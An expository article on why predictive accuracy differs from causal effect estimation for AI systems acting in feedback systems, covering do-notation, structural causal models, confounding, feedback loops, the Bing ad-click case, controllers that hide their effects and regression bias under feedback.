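# Causal inference versus correlational prediction for AI systems acting in multi-scale feedback systems

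## Prediction, intervention and feedback

A predictive model estimates one quantity from others, such as tomorrow's rain from today's air pressure, or a borrower's chance of repaying from a credit history. Most machine learning consists of fitting such models to recorded data. The builders usually hold out part of the data and judge the model by how close its estimates come on that part. Causal inference, a field with roots in statistics, economics, epidemiology and computer science, is used to estimate what would happen if somebody changed something.

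A model can predict outcomes well but estimate the effects of actions badly. This matters once its output guides an action, because the action changes the system that produced the data. It matters most in markets, medicine, traffic, supply chains and the climate, where the effects of an action feed back to its causes, often after a delay and through other parts of the system. Data from these fields also tend to come from systems that someone was already controlling. The rule that turns observations into actions, whether a person or a machine follows it, is called the policy, and introducing a new model usually changes it.

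### Seeing and doing

P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome y among the cases in which x happens to hold. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody sets x from outside, which is called an intervention. The do-notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, explains that P(y | x) covers only the cases in which x occurred, while P(y | do(x)) covers the whole population after the action.

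A barometer's needle predicts rain, but moving the needle does not change the weather. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) gives a numerical example. Air pressure is high or low with equal chance, and the barometer reads it correctly 90% of the time. High pressure brings sunshine 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The probability of sunshine after a high reading, P(sun | high), is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The barometer also has a button that forces the reading to high. The probability of sunshine after a press, P(sun | do(high)), is 0.5, the same as with no barometer.

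Ashton gave this problem to two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn a policy by trial and error. The learner is a dog that earns 8 points for a walk in the sun without a coat, loses 8 for the same walk in the rain, and loses 1 for each period it spends waiting or pressing the button. Going out on a genuine high reading earns about 5 points on average, and going out on a forced one earns nothing on average. When the pressure itself was hidden, DQN learned in all ten training runs to press the button whenever the reading was low and then walk out without a coat, averaging 2.05 points. The other algorithm, A2C, learned in all ten runs to wait for a genuine high reading, and averaged 4.15. Ashton's tentative explanation is that DQN trains on a store of past experiences that omits the previous action, so it mixes genuine and forced readings together. Both algorithms are old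 and were run at their default settings, and the result doesn't indicate what current systems would do. It does show that a learner can intervene thousands of times during training and still confuse the two probabilities if its records don't distinguish genuine readings from forced ones.

### Equations that an action replaces

A structural causal model makes the distinction exact. It is a list of equations, one per variable, each stating what sets that variable. Kaddour and colleagues write the general form as

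x_i := f_i(pa_i, ε_i)

where pa_i stands for the direct causes of x_i (its "parents") and ε_i for everything unmeasured that also affects it. The sign := means that the left side takes its value from the right side, and never the reverse. For the barometer, the model has three lines:

pressure := ε₁
needle := f(pressure, ε₂)
rain := g(pressure, ε₃)

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others alone. Under do(needle = high), the middle line becomes "needle := high". The equation for rain does not contain the needle, so nothing happens to the rain. In probabilities, summing over the possible pressures:

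P(rain | needle) = Σ P(rain | pressure) · P(pressure | needle)
P(rain | do(needle)) = Σ P(rain | pressure) · P(pressure)

Only the last factor differs. Someone who reads the needle learns about the pressure, and someone who sets the needle learns nothing.

The same procedure works where the action does have an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, in which the knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. If the knob is on high and somebody forces the flame to low by other means, the knob and the gas level stay at high, but the meat comes out rare. Replacing a variable's equation can change the variable's effects but not its causes. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) treats rent control the same way, as replacing the equation for an apartment's rent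 with a fixed number.

All of this assumes that the other equations stay the same, which may be false. A supply equation that includes rent will capture landlords' response if they withdraw flats because the rent is low. But if they withdraw flats because the law makes them expect harsher ones, the supply equation itself has changed, and the model gives the wrong answer.

### Two ways for a correlation to mislead

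A confounder is a common cause of an action and an outcome, which makes them correlate even if the action has no effect. Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients who would probably recover anyway. Even if both treatments work equally well, the records will show worse results for the expensive one because the doctor gives it to sicker patients. This pattern can help a model predict recovery as long as the doctor keeps assigning treatments the same way. But a hospital that dropped the expensive treatment because of this pattern would not improve its patients' health.

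Randomized trials deal with confounding by physically carrying out the intervention that a causal model represents by replacing an equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models gives the example of a drug for high blood pressure. Education and health insurance normally affect who takes the drug, but in the trial a coin flip decides, so they no longer have an effect.

In reverse causation, the supposed effect is really the cause. The pressure in an espresso machine's boiler moves the needle on its gauge, so the gauge readings predict the pressure very well, but breaking the gauge and setting it to zero does not change the pressure. Observing two variables is often not enough to tell which one affects the other. *Generative Flow Networks*, a 2025 thesis, illustrates this with a barometer and the weather. Daily records show that the two are statistically dependent,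 but ruling out an effect of the barometer on the weather requires moving the needle. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) points out that a decision-maker who does not know the direction of causation cannot tell whether moving the barometer will affect the weather. Time stamps may not settle the direction, since the needle falls before the rain arrives but does not cause it.

### Loops and delays

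In a feedback loop, a chain of causes starts at a variable and later returns to it. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) distinguishes two kinds. A reinforcing loop strengthens a change in whichever direction it began. For example, interest raises a bank balance, and the larger balance earns more interest. A balancing loop counteracts departures from some level, as when a thermostat turns on the heater in a cold room. A link in a loop is positive if cause and effect move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions. The loop is reinforcing if the product of its links' signs is positive and balancing if it is negative.

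Machine-learning systems can form either kind of feedback loop. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe a speech recognizer that works poorly for non-native speakers. Some of them stop using it, so the next round of training data contains fewer of their voices, and the product may get worse for those who remain. The developers may not notice, because the dissatisfied users who left no longer appear in the data.

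A balancing loop tends towards equilibrium, the state a system settles into once its loops have finished responding. A delay can prevent it from reaching that state. *Balancing Loops with Delays*, from The Systems Thinker, describes a factory at full capacity with a growing backlog of orders. New capacity takes time to build, and once it raises production, the backlog can fall too far. Managers then cut production, and the backlog grows again.

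A delay of one week can make a balancing loop oscillate indefinitely. Let x be the backlog minus its target, and suppose that each week the manager removes the whole reported excess. With up-to-date figures, an excess of 10 orders is gone in a week. If the manager works from last week's figure instead, x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−1). After two weeks at 10, the excess runs 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, and this six-week cycle repeats indefinitely. Removing half the reported excess makes the swings die away, and removing more than all of it makes them grow. The loop is a balancing one in every case, but its behaviour depends on the delay and on how strongly the manager reacts. A forecast of next week's backlog could be excellent without showing that a stronger reaction will make the swings worse.

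Loops also seem to cause trouble for structural causal models. If aspirin affects headaches and headaches affect aspirin, the arrows form a circle and there is no equation to start from. The usual remedy is to give each variable a time. Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs*, work through this very example (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of arrows with no circles in it). A headache at eight leads to an aspirin at nine, which leads to less of a headache at ten. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide for epidemiologists, writes the pattern as Y₀ → A₁ → Y₂. The circle has become an ordinary chain. For the thermostat, the equations are

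heater(t) := h(temperature(t))
temperature(t+1) := g(temperature(t), heater(t), weather(t))

Replacing the heater's equation at a single moment is a one-off intervention. Replacing it at every moment is a change of policy.

The remedy has limits, because a variable that sums over several moments can bring the circle back, as Reisach and colleagues point out. For example, a week's aspirin total and headache total affect each other, because some of the pills came before some of the headaches and some came after. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, attributes circles in physical systems to modellers leaving out time, but accepts models with circles as legitimate descriptions of systems at equilibrium, provided that their equations can be solved. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) gives an engineering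 example, in which damage to a material under load changes the stress, the balance of forces then changes the strain, and the strain changes the damage, all within one time step. Predicting the effect of an intervention there means solving all the equations together. Whether a loop looks like a chain or a circle thus depends partly on how often somebody takes measurements.

### What "multi-scale" means

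People call a system multi-scale for three different reasons, and each of them can mislead a model in its own way.

Feedback loops in the same system can run at different speeds. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature within minutes. Over years, the heating bills may persuade the owner to insulate the house, which changes how the room responds to the same heater. A week of readings captures the fast loop but almost nothing of the slow one. Modellers often treat slow variables as constants, which works over short periods. Kalinin warns against confusing slow variables with constants, because slow variables do change, and the equations for the fast variables change with them.

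The effects of an intervention can also spread across space. Closing a lane at one junction backs up traffic to the next. Drivers turn off into side streets, which fill up, and some rejoin the main road further along. Someone who measured traffic only at the first junction might conclude that the closure had done little harm.

Scale can also refer to parts and totals. On a music service, each listener's plays add to a song's popularity. If the service recommends popular songs, the total then affects what those listeners hear. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, notes that a recommender that slightly favours some creators at first may open a gap in popularity that grows exponentially. Aggregation means replacing fine measurements with sums or averages. By Ford's definition, modellers group components for simplicity when the group behaves, in the respect that matters,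 as the components would separately. Total plays may satisfy that condition for forecasting next month's traffic but not for deciding whom to recommend.

### What a low error leaves open

Held-out records come from the same system, under the same policy, as the records used for fitting. Let s be a situation, a an action, and L(s, a) the model's average error for that pair. The error on held-out data is then, up to sampling noise,

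Σ P_old(s) · π_old(a | s) · L(s, a)

where P_old(s) is how often the situation arose under the old policy and π_old(a | s) is how often the old policy chose that action in it. If the old policy never chose a in situation s, the weight is zero. The model's estimate for that pair could be anything at all and the score would be the same.

Lending is the standard example. A bank observes repayment only for the loans it grants, as Pagan and colleagues note, just as an employer learns about the skills only of the people it hires. Two models could agree on every kind of applicant the bank has accepted but disagree about a kind it has always refused, with one predicting that 90% would repay and the other 40%. Their held-out errors would be identical, and more records from the same bank would not show which model is right while it keeps refusing these applicants.

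Even for actions that the old policy sometimes took, confounding can make the estimated effect wrong. A new policy may also lead the system into situations that were rare before, so that P_old(s) no longer describes the situations in which the model is used. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Estimates for untried actions can still be correct. A model with well-established physics in its equations may extrapolate well, but then the physics is the reason to trust it, and the low error adds very little.

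Anyone building or judging such a system can take these problems roughly in the order they arise, starting with whether the decision needs a causal estimate or only a forecast. If it needs a causal estimate, the easiest evidence to get is usually in the existing system's logs, although the way the old policy chose its actions complicates the analysis. The builder then has to set the time span, area and level of detail, and choose inputs and training data that keep causes separate from effects. Before release, the builder tests the model in a setting where its outputs change its own later inputs. Live experiments come next, and they are difficult because treating one person or place may alter the outcome for another. After release, someone has to monitor the model because it now helps produce the data that will be used to judge it.

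## Deciding whether a predictive model is enough

Some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know the chance of rain, and a barometer is enough for that. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare this person with a policymaker in a drought who is considering paying for a rain dance. A study of rain could help both, but the policymaker needs to know whether the dance causes rain.

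A formula separates the two needs. Let a be the action, y the outcome and u(a, y) the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

du/da = ∂u/∂a + (∂u/∂y) · (∂y/∂a)

The term ∂u/∂a is the value of the action itself. For an umbrella, this depends on whether it rains, so the decision requires a forecast of y. The remaining term is the value the action has because it changes the outcome, and it contains ∂y/∂a, a causal effect. An umbrella does not affect the rain, so its causal term is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a rain dance as having no value in itself, which leaves only the causal term.

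Suppose carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of bother and getting wet is 5. Carrying it is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, so a forecast with accurate probabilities is enough to decide, whatever inputs it uses. But a forecast of 10% or 90% doesn't help anyone decide whether to do a rain dance, because that depends on whether dancing changes the chance of rain.

Hurricane forecasting in 2026 relies partly on machine-learned models. A predictive model is enough for forecasting where a storm will land, because the forecast does not change the storm's course. Forecasters can compare the forecast with the actual track afterwards and rank models by their errors. Deaths are harder to forecast this way because warnings make people leave. A model fitted to past storms could predict few deaths from a violent storm because people evacuated before similar ones. An official who took that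 prediction as a reason not to order an evacuation would be mistaking the effect of earlier evacuations for a property of the storm.

### When the effect is already known

A forecast can be enough to make a decision if somebody already knows what the action does. Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Recovery takes months and the benefits come later, so the operation does little for a patient who dies within the year. Doctors already understand what the operation does for arthritis, but they lack a good forecast of which patients will die within the year.

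Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a model to the insurance claims of 65,395 patients who had a hip or knee replacement in 2010, and tested it on another 32,695. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24.2% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. They estimate that giving those high-risk patients' operations to eligible people of median risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

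Even this case needs some causal assumptions. The patients most likely to die might also have been the ones surgery would help most. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues compared earlier doctor's visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and injections, and found no significant differences by predicted risk. The model was trained only on people who had the operation, but the simulation applied it to people who had not. If surgeons had turned some of them away for frailty that the claims did not record, the true gain would be smaller.

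Kleinberg and colleagues also count bail as a prediction problem. A judge must predict whether a defendant would commit a crime if released, and detention largely prevents that crime while it lasts. But some American courts use the same risk scores to choose defendants for supervised release, which can range from electronic tagging to counselling. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the evidence on supervised release as mixed. A high score can therefore be accurate enough to inform a decision about detention without showing that supervision would make the defendant less likely to reoffend.

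The model also has to predict the right quantity. A risk score for deciding whom to help should predict what happens without help, but many scores predict what happened under whatever help people used to get. Suppose a court sent reminders to 80% of a group of defendants, and reminders cut missed hearings from 30% to 10%. The records would show that 14% missed their hearings (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%), but that rate is correct only under the old policy. If the court stops sending reminders, 30% will miss their hearings, and if it reminds everyone, 10% will. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* recommends modelling the outcome under each decision separately, which avoids this problem as long as no unrecorded confounder influenced who got a reminder.

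### Drawing the loops

It isn't always obvious whether an action affects the predicted outcome, because the effect may take a long route. Drawing the route helps. The builder starts from the model's output and asks four questions:

1. Who, or what machine, acts on the output?
2. What does the action change, including what people record afterwards?
3. How long does the change take to appear?
4. Which other people, places or firms does it reach?

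The builder then repeats the last three questions for each thing that changed. An arrow back to the predicted quantity, or to one of the model's inputs, closes a feedback loop. The builder can leave out arrows that lead outside the area or period the decision concerns, but should record each omission.

Suppose a shop's buyer orders as many loaves of bread as the shop is forecast to sell. If the forecast is 80 and 100 customers want a loaf, the shop sells 80 and the forecast looks perfect. This feedback happens within a day. Over some weeks, customers who found empty shelves may go elsewhere, so that demand itself falls towards 80. If several shops use the same software, the bakery may respond to their smaller orders by cutting a shift. The forecast error stays near zero throughout, and the buyer never learns how many loaves the shop would have sold with a larger order.

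Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops into five types by which part of the decision process the decision affects. All five can occur together in lending.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward to be judged | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A loan changes the borrower's ability to repay |
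| Feature | The recorded characteristics | The credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
| ML model | The data for retraining or testing | The bank records repayment only for loans it granted |

Different types of feedback loop call for different checks. An applicant who opens several credit lines to improve a score changes the features but not their ability to repay, so the score predicts repayment less well. An applicant who responds to a refusal by paying off debts changes both. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people react strategically like this, whether or not they mean harm.

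Pagan and colleagues count an effect on the outcome as a loop only if somebody uses the outcome again, for instance to retrain the model. This distinction matters less to someone choosing an action. If a high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate, and the rate causes the default, the forecast has helped cause the outcome it predicted, even if nobody ever retrains the model. This is an example of performative prediction.

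Pagan and colleagues drew up the classification by discussing it among themselves, then checked it against 27 papers, many about fairness. It doesn't cover delay or reach, and the bakery's lost shift has no obvious row in the table. A drawing also doesn't show how strong a loop is. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that started with 496 users from one group and 504 from another that was less interested in the recommended item. Users who got no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was then larger. Someone who watched only the first few steps might have ignored that loop, but after 10,000 steps the second group had 89 members.

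### A better click model that could lose clicks

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a case from Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a more accurate model might have made the system worse. A model estimates the probability of a click for each ad and position, and the engine multiplies this estimate by the advertiser's bid to get a score. Ads whose score clears a minimum, called the reserve, can appear in the prominent "mainline" of the results page. Others may end up in the sidebar, where fewer people notice them. The proposed change was to have the model also use its estimate for the top mainline ad when estimating clicks on the second.

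To test whether this input was informative, Bottou and colleagues randomly sampled pages served during three consecutive hours, 2,000 on which the top ad's estimate was below 15% and 2,000 from the rest. They then counted clicks on the second ad.

| Top ad's estimate | All pages | Second ad's own estimate low | Second ad's own estimate high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% (124/2000) | 5.1% (92/1823) | 18.1% (32/176) |
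| High | 7.5% (149/2000) | 4.8% (71/1500) | 15.6% (78/500) |

(The percentages and counts are as printed, and a few do not match exactly.)

Over all pages, the second ad does better below a strong top ad than below a weak one, but it does worse when only pages with similar estimates for the second ad are compared. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because the second ad's estimate is high on 25% of the pages with a strong top ad but on only 9% of the others. If both groups had the same mix of high and low estimates as all the pages together, the second ad's rate would be about 7.3% below a weak top ad and 6.6% below a strong one.

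Bottou and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a confounder, the user's intention. People who are looking for something to buy click more on every ad, and their searches also produce high estimates for every ad. Splitting the pages by the second ad's estimate removes some of this confounding, but probably not all of it, because Bing didn't record the user's intention and the estimate is only a rough stand-in for it. Bottou and colleagues compare this with a study of kidney stones, in which surgery had the better success rate for both small and large stones but the worse rate overall, because doctors gave surgery to the harder cases. In that study, the researchers could split the patients by the confounder itself, stone size, because the doctors knew it.

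The samples are also small. The difference over all pages is 1.3 percentage points, and after equalizing the mix it is 0.7 points in the other direction. Each difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance alone could produce either one. The table illustrates how such data can mislead, but it is weak evidence about how ads affect each other.

But if the pattern is real, the new model would predict clicks more accurately and lower its estimates for the second ad on commercial searches. As an invented example, suppose an advertiser bids $2 and the reserve is $0.10. The old click estimate of 6%, multiplied by the bid, gives $0.12, so the ad appears in the mainline. The new and correct estimate of 4.5% gives $0.09, so the ad moves to the sidebar, where perhaps 1% of users click on it. Over a thousand pages, the ad now gets 10 clicks instead of 45. The prediction error fell, but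 Microsoft had set its reserve to suit the old estimates.

Bottou and colleagues say only that the net result is "probably" a loss of clicks and money. Engineers could lower the reserve to compensate, but the data do not show where performance would end up, and an unknown confounder could reverse the analysis. There are also slower feedback loops, in which users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads or leave for a competitor, and advertisers adjust their bids to the returns they see. Showing fewer ads might therefore earn more over a year, but three hours of click data cannot show this. To judge the new input, engineers have to estimate how the whole system would behave with it, either by running a live experiment or by reweighting logged data.

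### When a biased score picks the right people

Not every decision about an action needs an accurate causal estimate. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) point out in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that a yes-or-no choice depends only on which side of a threshold the effect lies. If an offer is worth sending whenever it raises the chance of a purchase by at least 1 percentage point, a model that estimates a true effect of 8 points as 14 still leads to the right decision.

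The example below uses invented customers to show when bias matters. The last column comes from logs in which the firm sent offers mostly to customers who were already likely to buy, so it counts some purchases that would have happened anyway as effects of the offer.

| Customer | Buys without offer | Buys with offer | True effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 48% | +8 | +14 |
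| B | 20% | 23% | +3 | +5 |
| C | 5% | 5.2% | +0.2 | +0.6 |

Every estimate is too high, but the firm still makes the right choices, sending offers to A and B but not to C. Even a plain forecast of who will buy puts the customers in the right order. Now suppose that A is a loyal customer whose chance of buying rises only from 40% to 40.5%. The same bias of 6 points makes the estimate for A 6.5, which is above both the threshold and the estimate for B. The firm wastes an offer on A, and if it can afford only one offer, it picks A over B and gains half a point instead of three.

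A biased estimate can be the better choice if it is less noisy. Suppose the true effect is 3 points and the threshold for acting is 1. A small experiment gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 4, so the estimate falls below the threshold and leads to the wrong decision 31% of the time. A large set of confounded logs gives estimates centred on 2 with a standard error of 0.5, which lead to the wrong decision only 2% of the time. If worse confounding centred the estimates on 0.5, the decision would be wrong 84% of the time, and collecting more logs would push that towards 100%. The firm cannot tell from the logs alone which of these situations it is in.

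Fernández-Loría and Provost tested a non-causal score on data from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown an ad to a random 85% of about 14 million users. They trained one decision tree to estimate the ad's effect and another to predict purchases and similar responses among users who had not seen the ad. The second tree had less than a sixth as much data, but choosing targets with it produced at least as many responses among held-out users at every level of spending. The features that predicted responses also predicted the ad's effect, and responses were much easier to learn than the effect.

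Outcome scores are likely to be a reasonable substitute for effect estimates when outcomes and effects are correlated, when outcomes are easier to estimate, and when the score is used only to rank people. The correlation can fail in customer retention, where an incentive sent to the customers most likely to leave may do nothing for them, or may even prompt some to go. The Criteo result also depended on randomization, because without it nobody could have known that the simpler tree's selections were good.

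*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) made a similar comparison with five randomized trials. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people with worse expected outcomes gained more on average, but gains varied widely. When the estimates were accurate, choosing people by estimated effect did much better than choosing by risk. This held even after Sharma and Wilder deliberately biased the data, and even for a policymaker who gave extra weight to the worst off. But the features in most of the trials were not good enough to produce accurate estimates, so they had to let the model see part of the outcomes in advance.

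Both studies thus attribute much of the difficulty to estimating how effects differ between people. Both also concern one-off decisions about separate individuals. In a system with strong feedback loops, however, a score that works today can stop working because people adapt to the decisions based on it. If loyal customers get every offer, they may learn to wait for one, and the correlation between buying and responding to offers may disappear. A builder who uses an outcome score in such a system assumes that this correlation will hold under the new policy, and should at least test that assumption on a small randomized group.

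### What the theorems about capable agents prove

Some recent theorems appear to support the hope that a capable enough system will learn causal structure by itself, but this conclusion depends heavily on their assumptions.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. They then change the environment by local interventions, which set or shift a variable without reference to the others, and by random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. If it chooses optimally after every change, its choices determine the full causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. This holds for almost all decision problems in which the best choice depends on the environment's probabilities. If the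 agent falls slightly short of optimal, its choices determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

The barometer shows why this is plausible. An agent deciding whether to take an umbrella must ignore the needle after somebody jams it, but expect rain after the air pressure drops. Doing well in both cases requires knowing that pressure drives both the needle and the rain. The proof extends this idea by varying the mixture of interventions until the agent's decision switches, then calculating the environment's probabilities from the switching points.

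The theorem assumes that the causal graph has no cycles and that the agent can adapt to interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the environment. The theorem therefore covers deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which does not affect the rain, but not actions meant to change the weather or actions in any market or hospital where they feed back into the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but have not proved it.

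Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to change the environment. Their agent pursues goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

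|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 when n is 10 and 0.07 when n is 100. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability by having the agent choose between two goals, such as reaching the next state at most k times in a number of tries or reaching it more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing, and the value of k at which it switches goals gives the estimate.

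This proof applies only to a finite environment that the agent observes completely, in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. A slow drift in the system, such as users gradually learning to ignore ads, violates the last condition. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from agents that care only about the immediate next step, and many systems that score one case at a time are close to being such agents. Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't establish which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, or that the agent uses the model encoded in its choices.

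In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and for agents that see only part of the environment. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals suffice for agents that do not randomize. The extension to hidden states requires goals stated in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent may succeed without knowing how the environment works. In the extreme case where all states look alike, its best choices do not depend on the environment's probabilities. Deployed models are usually in a similar position, because their builders score them on recorded observations.

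According to all three results, if an agent does well across a wide range of changes or goals, its behaviour encodes a model of the environment. To apply these results to a particular trained model, the builder would first have to show that it does well across such a range. Low error on held-out records is not enough, because those records cover only one set of conditions. If the builder could run the interventions needed to test the model across the range, the same interventions could be used to measure the effects directly.

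The theorems are more useful for ruling models out. Richens and Everitt note that no training method lets an agent learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. Bing's three hours of clicks are consistent with a strong top ad helping the second ad, harming it or having no effect on it. A model of any size trained on those clicks alone could not be relied on to choose well after the engine changes how it places ads.

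## Estimating effects from the logs of a controlled system

The logs of an existing system are easy to get, but the better its policy worked, the less an analyst may be able to learn from them about what actions do. For example, a good thermostat holds a house at 20 °C all winter. The heater works hardest on the coldest days, but the house stays at nearly the same temperature, so the log shows almost no correlation between heater output and indoor temperature. An analyst who didn't know about the thermostat might conclude that the heater has no effect on the temperature.

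### A controller that hides its own effect

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a very simple system of this kind. A controller tries to hold a variable P at zero by adjusting its action O. A disturbance D stands for everything else that affects P:

rate of change of O = −k·P
P = O + D

The gain k, which sets how strongly the controller reacts, is 100. The disturbance varies randomly on a timescale of about a second, while the controller corrects an error within about a hundredth of a second.

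Over a run of 1,000 simulated seconds, the action and the controlled variable had a correlation of 0.002, although each directly causes the other. The disturbance and the controlled variable had a correlation of 0.043, which Kennaway also counts as indistinguishable from zero. The action and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although neither directly affects the other. The disturbance affects the action only through the controlled variable, which correlates with neither of them.

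The −0.999 arises because the controller keeps P close to zero, so O must be close to −D. The 0.002 follows from the first equation, which makes P proportional to the rate of change of O. Over a run of length T, the average of O times its rate of change is (O(T)² − O(0)²)/2T. If O stays within bounds, this average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Collecting more data therefore makes the correlation smaller, and changing the gain does not restore it.

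Many methods for learning a causal graph from records assume faithfulness, which means that a correlation, including one calculated with other variables held fixed, is zero only if the graph forces it to be zero. Kennaway sums this up as "no causation without correlation". A controller systematically makes two causal routes cancel, because whenever the disturbance pushes P up, the action pushes it down by almost the same amount. The usual defence of faithfulness, that such routes would cancel exactly only by coincidence, therefore does not apply. An algorithm that started by deleting the links between uncorrelated variables would delete the real links and keep only a false one between action and disturbance.

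Measuring the disturbance solves the problem only if the measurement is almost complete. Since P = O + D, the sum of the action O and the disturbance D correlates perfectly with P. But when Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the correlation fell to 0.13, because the unmeasured part was about seven times as large as the variation the controller had left in P.

Kennaway concludes that no method that needs faithfulness applies to such systems. This is a strong objection to learning from passive records but a much weaker one to experiments. In another of the simulations, the controller's target also moved at random, and the correlation between the action and the controlled variable rose to 0.72. Moving the target changes the action for a reason unrelated to the disturbance, so the controlled variable's response to the action becomes visible in the log.

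Pushing on the controlled variable itself works less well. A candle placed next to a thermostat cools the rest of the room, because the thermostat turns down the furnace. An attempt to set such a variable from outside either overpowers the controller, which takes it out of its normal operation, or adds one more disturbance for it to cancel. But if something that should obviously change a variable leaves it where it was, a controller is probably regulating it.

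### How feedback biases a regression

The size of the error is easy to calculate for a loop without delays. Let y be an outcome, measured as its distance from a target, and u the action:

y = b·u + v
u = −k·y + r

Here b is the effect that the analyst wants to know, v is everything else that affects the outcome, and k is the strength of the controller's reaction. The last term, r, is excitation, meaning variation that somebody deliberately adds to the action, independent of the system's state. Solving the two equations together gives

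u = (r − k·v) / (1 + bk)
y = (b·r + v) / (1 + bk)

The action contains v because the controller reacts to it. This makes v a confounder. A regression of y on u divides their covariance by the variance of u, so with unlimited data it yields

(b·var(r) − k·var(v)) / (var(r) + k²·var(v))

Suppose that b = 2, k = 5 and var(v) = 1.

| Standard deviation of r | Regression's estimate of b | Standard deviation of y |
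|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.64 |

With no excitation, the estimated effect of u on y is −1/k, or −0.2. This is the controller's rule, u = −5y, solved for y. Every record satisfies y = −0.2u exactly, so the error on held-out records is zero, but the true effect is positive. An operator who raised u to lower y would raise y instead.

Stronger excitation reduces the bias but makes y more variable. If nobody controlled the system, y would have a standard deviation of 1. With excitation strong enough to bring the estimate to 1.87, the standard deviation is more than 3.

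A different calculation gets the right answer with much weaker excitation. Because r is independent of v,

cov(y, r) = b·var(r) / (1 + bk)
cov(u, r) = var(r) / (1 + bk)

and the first divided by the second is b. Economists call r an instrumental variable. The method requires a record of r, and r must affect the outcome only through the action. In large samples, the standard error is about (1 + bk)·sd(v) / (√n · sd(r)), which is 11 / (√n · sd(r)) in this example. If r has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of y rises only to 0.20, and 10,000 records estimate b to within about 0.11. A hundred records would give a standard error of 1.1, which is too large to be of much use.

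Real systems respond with delays, so b depends on how fast the action changes. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (Evers, Voorhoeve and Oomen, 2020) gives the same bias formula for each frequency, with the power of r and v at that frequency in place of their variances. At frequencies where the excitation has no power, the regression again returns the inverse of the controller's rule. An engineer who varied the action only slowly could therefore get the response to slow changes roughly right and the response to fast changes completely wrong.

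In a system with several controllers, "the effect of the action" can mean the effect with the other controllers' outputs held fixed or the effect after those controllers respond. Suppose that one unit of heat in room A warms that room by 1 degree and, through a thin wall, room B by 0.8 degrees, and that heat in room B acts the same way. Room B has a thermostat that cuts its heating by 10 units for each degree of warming. A unit of heat in room A then warms that room by only 0.42 degrees, because room B's heater reduces its output. Evers and colleagues call this smaller response the equivalent plant ("plant" is the engineers' word for the system under control). An engineer who excites only room A's heater measures this response, and it is the right number to use if room B's thermostat will stay in place. A new model that will run both heaters needs the separate effect of each heater on each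 room, and measuring those effects requires exciting each heater independently.

### Direct, indirect and joint methods

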